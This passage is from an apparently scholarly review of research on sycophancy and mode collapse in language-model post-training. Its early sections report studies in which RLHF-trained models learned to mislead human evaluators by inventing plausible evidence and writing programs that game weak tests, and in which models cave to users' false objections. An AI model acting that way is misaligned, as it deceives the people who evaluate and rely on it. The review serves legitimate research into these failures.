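Raters can also reward a wrong answer because they don't notice the error. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes such mistakes more common. No user states an opinion in this experiment, so it measures persuasion rather than agreement, but the policy learns from rater errors in the same way.

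The researchers used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. The first was to answer a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice. The second was to write a program. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of arguments about such questions and the other on general chatbot comparisons. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest of the available tests. This imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

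The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The last column of the table covers questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
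|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They weren't trying less, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training and spent slightly longer on programs after training.

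The trained models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning in general.

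However, the flaw was unusually severe. In a later review, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model didn't see the story, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded good, and the policy usually had no way to find the right answer.

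Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they restored the truncation but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, a less serious defect. Wen and colleagues argued that the missing context was realistic because people with little time can't check a long text either. The human results still show that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models, but the results are poor evidence of how often this happens when the policy and the reward model are given the necessary information.

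### Remedies for the reward and the policy

The easiest remedy to apply in these studies changes only the reward model's input, so it needs no new labels or training. Sharma and colleagues put a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. In best-of-n sampling, the reward model consistently selected less sycophantic responses with this exchange than without it. But the exchange can't make a reward model penalize a claim it can't identify as false, and even with it the reward model was much worse than the oracle at picking truthful responses to misconceptions.

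Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, alter the score itself. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell sycophantic from non-sycophantic responses by the reward model's internal activations. The new reward is

new reward = original reward − λ × probe score

The researchers set λ so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the original reward across responses to the same prompt. Shapira and colleagues use a penalty of similar form, but they apply it only when a response endorses a false belief, and they derive its size from theory.

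In the main test, a language model commented on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. Best-of-n sampling with the original reward model, UltraRM, made the comments depend more on the user's opinion as n rose to 32. With the penalty, the comments depended less on the user's opinion as n rose. The method requires labeled examples of sycophancy and access to the reward model's activations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. Papadatos and Freedman didn't train a policy against the new reward, and they left for later work whether the penalty makes responses worse. Training would also exploit the probe's mistakes more than choosing among 32 samples does.

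A third remedy fine-tunes the policy without changing the reward. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) generated prompts in which the user's opinion has no bearing on the truth. They turned labeled examples from 17 public datasets into claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. The user, a fictional professor, agrees or disagrees with the claim at random, and the model learns to give the correct answer either way.

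The model must already be able to classify the claims in the fine-tuning data correctly. Otherwise the correct answers follow no pattern it can detect, and it may learn to respond at random whenever a user states an opinion. Wei and colleagues therefore removed every claim that the model got wrong when no opinion was attached. Without this step, a 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically after fine-tuning.

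They also tested the models on absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before the remedy, the larger models rejected these sums when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user agreed with them. Afterward, the larger models rejected them almost every time, but the 8-billion-parameter model always accepted them. On questions of opinion, models repeated the user's view 5 to 10% less often. According to Papadatos and Freedman, that reduction came from survey questions about language research and didn't carry over to politics or philosophy. The survey questions are the most similar to the training template, in which the professor has a doctorate in linguistics.

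The fine-tuning took 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest, which had 540 billion parameters. Because the fine-tuning adds new behavior on top of whatever earlier training produced, its success is not evidence of where the sycophancy came from.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the developer asks a question with and without the text that sways the model, then trains the model to give its answer to the plain version in both cases. The paper compares this with a form of DPO that also pushes the model away from the answer it gave when swayed. For the bread question, either method would teach the model to explain starch recrystallization whether or not the user mentions the fridge. Neither method can help if the model's answer to the plain version is wrong.

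### Sycophancy from comparisons that don't reward agreement

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) show in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that biased raters are not the only cause of sycophancy, so removing comparisons in which agreement beat correction can fail to prevent it. They studied OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published its training data and intermediate checkpoints.

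Their test uses 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answers correctly at first. The user then objects in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time. The rate rose to 32% after DPO and stayed about the same through a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatic checks.

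A human preference for flattery cannot explain that jump. In about half of the DPO data, the preferred response came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of models. Users corrected a fact in only 11 conversations in the dataset, and the model didn't cave in any of them. When just one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

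The difference between the two teacher models can explain it. Suppose model C writes every preferred response and model R every rejected one. Given two unlabeled responses, the odds that C wrote y₁ and R wrote y₂, as opposed to the reverse, are

[C(y₁) × R(y₂)] / [C(y₂) × R(y₁)]

where C(y) and R(y) are the probabilities that each model gives to response y. The logarithm of these odds is r(y₁) − r(y₂), if r(y) = log [C(y) / R(y)]. This is the Bradley-Terry form, so r is the reward that fits the labels best. It is high for anything that C does more often than R, whether or not that makes a response better.

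Qwen3-32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. If the reward extends to conversations with objections, the reward for giving in is about log 22.5, or 3.1 points. The training data contained almost no such conversations, so the formula doesn't guarantee this, but the experiments support it. Across 15 new training runs with different pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

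Before training, the model gave in 12% of the time. Training on the Qwen pairs with their original labels raised this to 35%. Training on the same prompts and responses with the labels reversed, so that the small model's responses were marked as preferred, lowered it to 0.6%. Six other training methods that contrast preferred with rejected responses raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone raised it less than half as much as DPO did.

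Blank and colleagues filtered out the 60,000 most suspicious comparisons with a method that had removed most of another unwanted behavior from a DPO-trained model, but sycophancy did not change. Training on about 75,000 randomly chosen comparisons was enough to produce the full increase in sycophancy. Blank and colleagues suggest using teachers with similar rates of sycophancy, for instance by having an AI judge choose among responses from many models. Training on the half of the data built with such a judge raised sycophancy less than half as much as training on the full dataset.

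These results don't contradict the covariance formula, because the implicit reward may well favor agreement in conversations with objections. But they show that such a reward need not come from a bias in the recorded choices. A developer who audits the comparisons for flattery could find none and still train a sycophantic model.

### The dispute over where sycophancy begins

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue that preference training is a secondary cause of sycophancy. They tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters, at each major checkpoint. One benchmark measures how often a model drops a correct answer under escalating rebuttals, a second how often it sides with the user's opinion, and a third how much it flatters or accommodates users who ask for advice. Each cell in the table gives the scores, in percent, after pretraining,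 after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training.

| Model | Rebuttals | Opinions | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 65.9, 53.4, 48.0 | 71.4, 91.8, 91.8 | 41.2, 76.6, 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 | 78.4, 60.5, 63.8 | 71.6, 79.6, 81.8 | 52.9, 83.9, 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 | 59.0, 50.9, 45.1 | 72.1, 84.8, 92.0 | 47.5, 74.5, 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. One of the largest late increases, 11.7 points on opinions for OLMo 3, came from the final stage, which uses automatic checks instead of preferences.

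Wei and colleagues had earlier found something similar in Google's PaLM models. Fine-tuning on instructions, without any reward model, made the 8-billion-parameter version repeat users' opinions 26% more often. They suggest that a model trained to follow instructions may not learn to distinguish a user's opinion from a request.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Fine-tuning and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets were all for fine-tuning.

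This part of the argument is weaker because counting examples assumes that each one has a similar effect under either method. But Blank and colleagues found that the same preferred responses had more than twice the effect when DPO contrasted them with rejected ones. The measure may also pick up a cheerful tone, since the top datasets were full of words like "glad" and "fun".

DPO raised the rate at which OLMo 3 gave in from 12% to 32% in Blank and colleagues' test, but only from 60.5% to 63.8% under Yang and colleagues' rebuttals. These rebuttals can include a justification or a citation, which may be enough to sway the model even before DPO. Blank and colleagues' short objections leave more room for an increase. Both studies found that DPO slightly reduced Tülu 3's tendency to give in, so the effect depends on the training recipe, not just on whether it includes a preference stage.

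*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) explains more of the disagreement. The researchers ran multiple-choice questions on 13 checkpoints from five model families and separated two quantities that a count of changed answers combines. They measured the model's lead, which is the log-odds of its own answer over the one the user suggests, and the push, which is the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead. If a base model has a lead of 1 and its fine-tuned descendant has a lead of 4, a push of 2 changes only the base model's answer, even though the suggestion shifts the log-odds equally in both models.

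By this measure, models learn to defer to claims in the prompt during pretraining. Every base model tested moved toward the answer named in the prompt, and moved further when the prompt attributed that answer to a professor than to a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Later training mostly preserved each model's ranking of such sources. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work that found a similar response to suggested answers within the first few billion tokens of OLMo 2's pretraining.

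By contrast, the tendency to give in during a conversation grew after pretraining. When the user objected with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers. Every later checkpoint gave in more often than its base model, even when their answers had equal leads. Most of the released models dropped over half of their weakly held answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones. The increase was already present after supervised fine-tuning. DPO then raised the rate in OLMo 2 and lowered it in Tülu 3.

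Yao and colleagues conclude that each side was right about the behavior it had measured. They measured one-letter answers from models that don't reason first, most of which have 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also note that another group found 3- to 4-billion-parameter base models giving in to a bare challenge about half the time, so the behavior can appear before fine-tuning.

### Designs that separate the causes

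Comparing checkpoints can't fully rule out preference training as a cause of sycophancy, because the training stages aren't independent. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the fine-tuning data came from advanced models that had been through preference training. A model that learns to flatter by imitating this data may be reproducing the effect of another developer's reward model.

The results from these pipelines also don't rule out human raters as a source of sycophancy. The preference data for Tülu 3 came from an AI judge, and OLMo 3's came from an AI judge and a rule that ranked the larger model's response above the smaller model's. The results show that a pipeline can produce sycophancy without a reward model trained on people's choices, but not how much such a reward model adds when a developer uses one.

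Experiments that change one factor at a time give clearer evidence of what causes sycophancy. Blank and colleagues reversed the preference labels, which isolates the effect of the preference signal. Their comparison of DPO with fine-tuning on the same preferred responses isolates the effect of the contrast with rejected ones. Sharma and colleagues changed what the reward model read while keeping the policy and its samples fixed. This isolates the effect of the reward, but only for best-of-n sampling.

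To measure how much human raters contribute to sycophancy, a developer could fine-tune a base model on answers written by people, so that no earlier preference training affects the result. The developer would then train two reward models on the same pairs of responses, one with labels from ordinary raters and one with labels from raters who can check the facts, and optimize a copy of the fine-tuned model against each. Any difference in how often the two resulting policies endorse false beliefs would come from the raters' choices.

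## Where output diversity is lost during training

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the best-known early account of mode collapse in language models, attributed the problem to the wrong training method. A researcher writing as janus compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with davinci, which had only been pretrained. When janus asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there is no one answer to this question, and its next token often had a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97, while davinci spread its choices fairly evenly.

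Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities, didn't restore variety. The answers hardly changed at a temperature of 1.4 and became incoherent at 1.9. Rewriting the start of an answer often made little difference either, because the text drifted back to nearly the same closing sentence.

The post originally attributed all this to RLHF. janus added a correction after learning from several sources that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF for text-davinci-002. According to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up post from 2023, OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. Human ratings may therefore still have narrowed its output, though not through reinforcement learning. Two other examples in the original post do involve a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues' overoptimized summarizer wrote its summaries to one template, with misspellings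 such as "postponees". Another OpenAI policy, trained to write positive text, ended its stories at a wedding party.

The follow-up post also tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. It didn't particularly favor 97, and across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's probabilities weren't consistently more spread out than those of the two trained models. But a commenter objected that a model's wording can vary even if all its stories end the same way. The same commenter had found text-davinci-003's poems much more alike than text-davinci-002's, so whether RLHF had reduced diversity depended on what counted as diversity.

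### Four measures of diversity

Suppose a user asks about keeping bread in the fridge, and a model gives four answers:

- A: Cold makes bread go stale faster.
- B: Cold makes bread go stale slower.
- C: A refrigerated loaf hardens much sooner.
- D: Freeze any slices you won't eat.

The simplest measure is the share of words that are distinct. In the answers, 19 of the 24 words are distinct, or 79%. Researchers usually do the same for sequences of up to five words, average the results, and adjust for length, because longer texts repeat more words by chance.

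Embedding distance is meant to measure how much answers differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two answers is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Suppose the cosine is 0.8 for any two of A, B and C, and 0.4 between D and each of the others. The average cosine across the six pairs is 0.6, so the average distance is 0.4.

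A contradiction score uses a classifier to judge whether one answer implies or contradicts another. In simplified form, a pair gets 1 if the answers imply each other, −1 if they contradict each other, and 0 otherwise, and the score is 1 minus the average over pairs. Here A and C imply each other, B contradicts both, and D is neutral, which gives 1.17. A score above 1 means that more pairs contradict each other than imply each other.

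The Vendi Score estimates the effective number of different answers. The four-by-four matrix of cosines, divided by four, has eigenvalues λ of about 0.71, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.05. The score is exp(−Σ λ log λ), or about 2.3. Four identical answers would score 1, and four completely dissimilar ones would score 4.

| Answers | Distinct words | Embedding distance | Contradiction score | Effective number |
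|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 58% | 0.2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| A and C | 100% | 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| All four | 79% | 0.4 | 1.17 | 2.3 |

A and C make the same claim in different words, while A and B make opposite claims in almost the same words. Counting words makes A and C look more varied, but A and B score higher on contradiction. The two measures based on embeddings don't distinguish the pairs. A model could therefore lose every dissenting answer and still look more varied by word count because its vocabulary grew.

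All four can also miss the structure of a longer text. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) found that stories became less varied in their emotional arcs and types of opening, even in a model trained with methods meant to preserve diversity.

### Early comparisons of training stages

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured the change in output diversity in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, then trained it with PPO against a reward model fitted to the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from the model before PPO and 16 after.

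PPO greatly reduced the variety among summaries of the same post, both in word sequences and in embedding distance. The contradiction score barely changed, perhaps because summaries of the same post leave little room for contradiction. Although the PPO model's summaries were less varied, GPT-4 judged them to be better, including those of news articles, which neither stage of training had covered.

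Of the studies that compare stages, this one comes closest to the process that RLHF's critics have in mind, because its reward comes from human choices and its starting point is the fine-tuned model itself. It doesn't show whether the reward or PPO caused the loss. To address this, Kirk and colleagues used the same reward model for best-of-16. They took one summary per post and measured how much the summaries of different posts varied. PPO made the summaries slightly more alike, while best-of-16 left them at least as varied as before on the word and embedding measures, so the reward model alone can't explain PPO's effect.

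But this comparison leaves out variety among summaries of the same post, which PPO affected strongly, and covers only variety across posts, where its effect was small. Best-of-16 also optimizes the reward only mildly, and optimizing it harder might have made the outputs less varied under either method.

When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty coefficient β, the summaries lost quality, as expected, but summaries of the same post also became less varied. This is hard to reconcile with the formula for the optimal policy, in which a larger β keeps the policy closer to its more varied starting point. Some of the lost diversity probably arises as training moves toward the optimum, as in Sinha and colleagues' analysis.

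Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity between models trained to follow general instructions. They suspect this result is due to their diversity measures, which suit short texts. They also note that RLHF models tend to write longer answers, which confounds the comparison.

O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, also followed a controlled series of models through each stage of training. They distinguished the diversity of next-token predictions from the diversity of complete outputs, and found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently. This supports the commenter's objection that next-token entropy is a poor guide to how similar the finished texts are. It also limits what we can infer from the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next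 steps as a model writes. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found that alignment training substantially reduces the branching factor, which often falls further as a response goes on.

Models can also lose output diversity before any reward is involved. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, fine-tuned models on reasoning tasks and found that a single sample became more likely to be correct. The chance that at least one of several samples was correct fell quickly, however, and reinforcement learning afterward didn't restore it.

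### Three lineages of OLMo 3

The most detailed comparison is by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They tested 13 checkpoints of OLMo 3, all trained from one base model, on 15 tasks including summarization, mathematics, programming, story writing and contested questions. For each prompt they drew 16 samples at a temperature of 0.6. They compared only the final answers, without any written-out reasoning.

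The Think models reason before answering. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by the teacher models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly, and their 2.2 million fine-tuning examples came from a wider range of sources. Both groups then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

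The table gives the change at each stage in average embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

None of these stages optimizes a reward model trained on human preferences, and the DPO comparisons came mostly from other models rather than human raters. The study therefore tests rival explanations of mode collapse more than reward models. It does show that a model can lose most of its variety without a reward model, and that nearly all of the loss in the Think models came before they were trained on any preference data.

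Instruct fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, not the base model. The Think model had 38% of the base model's diversity, and Instruct fine-tuning raised that to 62%. The −38 in the table's Instruct row therefore combines an earlier 62-point loss with a 24-point recovery. Karouzos and colleagues credit the more varied data for the recovery, but acknowledge that it may partly be a general effect of retraining a collapsed model.

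They explain the DPO column by saying that the Think models had little variety left to lose. On three mathematics and programming tasks, DPO slightly increased their variety. But the two lineages used different DPO data. The Instruct set added multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. Nobody has trained the fine-tuned Think model on the Instruct pairs, or the fine-tuned Instruct model on the Think pairs, to see which difference matters.

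The RL-Zero models, trained without a KL penalty (which puts them outside GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis), may have kept their variety because training changed them so little. They solved between 50% and 61% of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Their result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that reinforcement learning is harmless to variety. During reinforcement learning, the Instruct models lost variety on the same problems equal to 37% of the base model's, more than in any other stage except supervised fine-tuning. Training with an automatic check can evidently narrow a model's answers a great deal, which fits Sinha and colleagues' account of how common correct answers crowd out rare ones.

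The loss of variety also depended on the kind of reward. RL-Zero models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, and those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that reasoning before answering leads a model toward one conclusion. They gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, so that the models answered at once. Accuracy dropped by 8 to 32 points on most of the checkable tasks, but the answers were as alike as before. The one notable exception was story writing, where diversity rose slightly. Answering without reasoning is an unfamiliar condition for these models, but the result suggests that training had already narrowed their outputs, with or without reasoning.

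The measures conflict most sharply on stories. The base model's 16 stories for a prompt amounted to 6.9 effectively different ones, compared with about 2.6 for the final Think and Instruct models. For Think, average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Judged by word sequences alone, the stories became far more varied with training, though the base model's low word-sequence score may partly reflect repetition, which is common in base models at low temperatures. The contradiction score stayed above 1 for every model, so the stories still differed in what happened.

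An AI judge nonetheless preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept essentially all of the base model's variety and won about half of their comparisons, as we'd expect, since their training didn't reward good stories.

### Discarded errors and real narrowing

Some loss of variety is welcome because wrong answers differ from right ones and from each other, so a model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring embedding distance both among all 16 samples and among only the correct ones. If variety falls as much among the correct answers as overall, none of the loss comes from discarding errors.

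The share of the diversity loss that remained among correct answers depended heavily on the task. It was 83% for instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit, and 57 to 64% for mathematics. On two sets of programming problems, it was 38% and less than 10%, so most of the measured loss there came from having fewer broken programs.

Less variety among correct answers is still a drawback, because many methods depend on samples that differ. One is majority voting, which takes the most common answer among 16 samples. It raised the base model's score on the grade-school problems by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4, though Think was already at 93% and had little room to improve. Two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems allow a fairer comparison. RL-Zero trained on mathematics had twice as much variety among its correct answers as Think without reasoning,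 and voting raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think.

Voting can also lower accuracy. On TruthfulQA, it did so for every model, because the most common answer was often the misconception that the question tested.

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures variety only among outputs that meet a quality threshold. Preference-tuned models lose variety in wording and sentence structure, but they score higher than base models on this measure. If a base model writes 16 very different stories and only three are readable, a tuned model that writes eight readable stories may offer more choice, even if those eight are more alike.

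Such filtering doesn't settle the matter for contested questions, which have no answer key for deciding which views to discard. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and controversial topics, the variety of the Think models' answers fell by 78%. Their answers still contradicted each other on balance, while the Instruct models' answers did not. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether the Think models were expressing different stances or were just incoherent, and none of their measures would show which views disappeared.

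### When the default can't be overridden

All of these studies measure a model's output when the prompt doesn't request a particular point of view. A narrow default might not matter much if users could override it. For example, a model that always advises users to take a good job far from their parents might still make a good case for staying when told to put family duty first.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether models trained toward one perspective can still adopt another on request. They call this ability "steerability", and they call concentration on one perspective in ordinary use "default collapse". Their multiple-choice questions offered two reasonable actions, one for each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 toward one end with supervised fine-tuning.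 They also trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and Llama-3.1 with RLHF.

With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions well before the end of one pass through the data. This included questions about work and family, which the training questions had left out. Steerability also fell, but more slowly. The models increasingly chose the trained side even when the prompt described the opposite principle and told them to follow it. Under DPO and RLHF, a smaller β made the loss of steerability worse. Steerability lasted longer when the models answered in their own words, and some that no longer picked the requested option could still argue for it.

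On most of the questions where steering failed, the models also couldn't identify which of the two actions matched the requested principle, so they were mostly not refusing. Dierking and colleagues then took Llama models whose steerability had dropped to near zero and trained them briefly to match actions to principles. Steerability and matching accuracy both rose above 90%, and the models largely kept their trained default. The matching questions were worded much like the steering prompts, so part of the recovery may be simple transfer between similar tasks. Still, the result suggests that steerability took little training to restore, and that a developer can keep a default without losing the ability to steer the model toward other principles.

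This experiment includes a reward model, but it was fitted to preferences in which the chosen side normally won every comparison. The experiment shows what a one-sided reward can do, but it doesn't show how one-sided real reward models are. Supervised fine-tuning had the same effect without any reward.

### Models that are too varied

Comparing a trained model with its base model assumes that the base model had the right amount of variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares models with people instead. Its measure is the probability that two independent model answers to the same prompt match, divided by the same probability for human answers. A ratio above 1 means that the model's answers are too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means that they are too varied (over-dispersed). For example, if 80% of people give one answer to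 a survey question and 20% give another, two people's answers match 68% of the time. If a model gives each answer half the time, two of its answers match 50% of the time, so the ratio is 0.74.

They tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. On three large opinion surveys, where the prompt described a demographic group, three of the models were clearly too uniform, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human level. On programming problems, where they measured similarity of program structure instead of exact matches, median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, and both Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Because Qwen3.5-4B was too uniform on surveys but too varied on code, it makes little sense to call a model collapsed without naming the task.

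Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on the human answers. Beyond about 3,000 survey examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for all four models on all three surveys. Fine-tuning also moved the ratio toward 1 on code, whether it started above or below 1. But small amounts of data could move the ratio away from 1. On one survey, early fine-tuning raised the ratio for Qwen3.5-2B from near the human level to 2.22.

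The paper's mathematics explains both results. Random error in a fitted model tends to make its answers too similar. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, and fine-tuning on a small sample gives either a 70–30 or a 30–70 split with equal probability. The average over many fits is correct, but two answers sampled from the same fitted model match 58% of the time, compared with 50% for answers from two people. Systematic error can make answers too varied, for instance when a model starts out more evenly spread than the people it is supposed to imitate. Both effects shrink as the fit improves, because the gap between the model's and people's matching probabilities can't exceed the square root of KL(people ‖ model). A divergence of 0.01 limits the gap to 10 percentage points.

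Supervised fine-tuning moves a model's output diversity toward that of its training data, so it doesn't inherently reduce diversity. The Think models may have lost so much diversity because they accurately imitated two teachers whose answers were much alike. Karouzos and colleagues recommend using more teachers for this reason, but confirming the explanation would require training models on the same prompts with different numbers of teachers, which they didn't do.

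## Trials of methods that preserve or restore diversity

Developers who want more varied answers can change the preference data, the training objective, the reward or the prompt. OLMo 3 lost much of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began. But preference data can reduce the variety of a model's answers further, even when raters never mistake a wrong answer for a right one.

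### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who compare responses favor familiar, predictable text, a tendency they call typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure and more readily believe statements that are easy to process. Zhang and colleagues use a base model's log-probability to measure how typical a response is, and write the reward as

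r(y) = true reward(y) + α × log reference(y)

where α is the strength of the bias.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a public dataset that rates each response separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and checked whether raters found the more typical response more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from the base model Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from another base model, GLM 4.5. At 0.57, a response one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair wins about 59% of the time.

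Correctness is only one part of quality, however, and the more typical response may also have been clearer or better organized. If so, raters were right to call it more helpful. In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was the more probable one about 54 to 62% of the time, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't hold correctness fixed in those datasets, and GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of them.

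Substituting the biased reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

policy(y) ∝ reference(y)^γ × exp(true reward(y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

because exp(α × log reference(y) / β) equals reference(y)^(α/β). Without the bias, equally good answers keep the ratio they had under the reference policy. With it, γ is above 1 and the common answers gain. Suppose the reference policy gives three equally good answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and squaring the probabilities and rescaling them gives about 66%, 24% and 11%.

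The measured bias could narrow a real policy very little or almost completely, depending on the length of the responses and the strength of optimization. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ would be 6.7, and the most common answer's share would rise from 50% to 97%. But Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For 100-token responses, the equivalent α is 0.0057, so γ is about 1.06 and the share rises only to 51%. Stronger optimization, with β = 0.001, brings γ back to 6.7.

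More comparisons wouldn't correct the bias. Skobelev and colleagues point out that even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve it, because it is in the preferences themselves.

Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias a fundamental cause of mode collapse, but they didn't train a policy on a reward with the bias removed. Their comparison of Tülu 3 checkpoints suggests that other causes mattered more in that model. The average embedding distance between poems was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the drop came before training on preference data, and those preferences came from an AI judge.

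### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, a remedy that changes only the prompt. They reason that a collapsed model gives its most likely response to any prompt. If the prompt requests one joke about coffee, the model gives the most familiar one, but if it requests five jokes with their probabilities, the model gives a list that can approximate the range of jokes it learned in pretraining.

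One method is to prompt the model for five randomly sampled responses, each with a numeric probability. A variant is to request responses from the tails of the distribution, each with a probability below 0.10. Lowering that threshold makes the responses more varied.

On poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling raised embedding distance to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level with an ordinary prompt. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

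| Task | One at a time | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a plain list produced nearly all of the gain for jokes but almost none for stories, where the gain came from also asking for probabilities.

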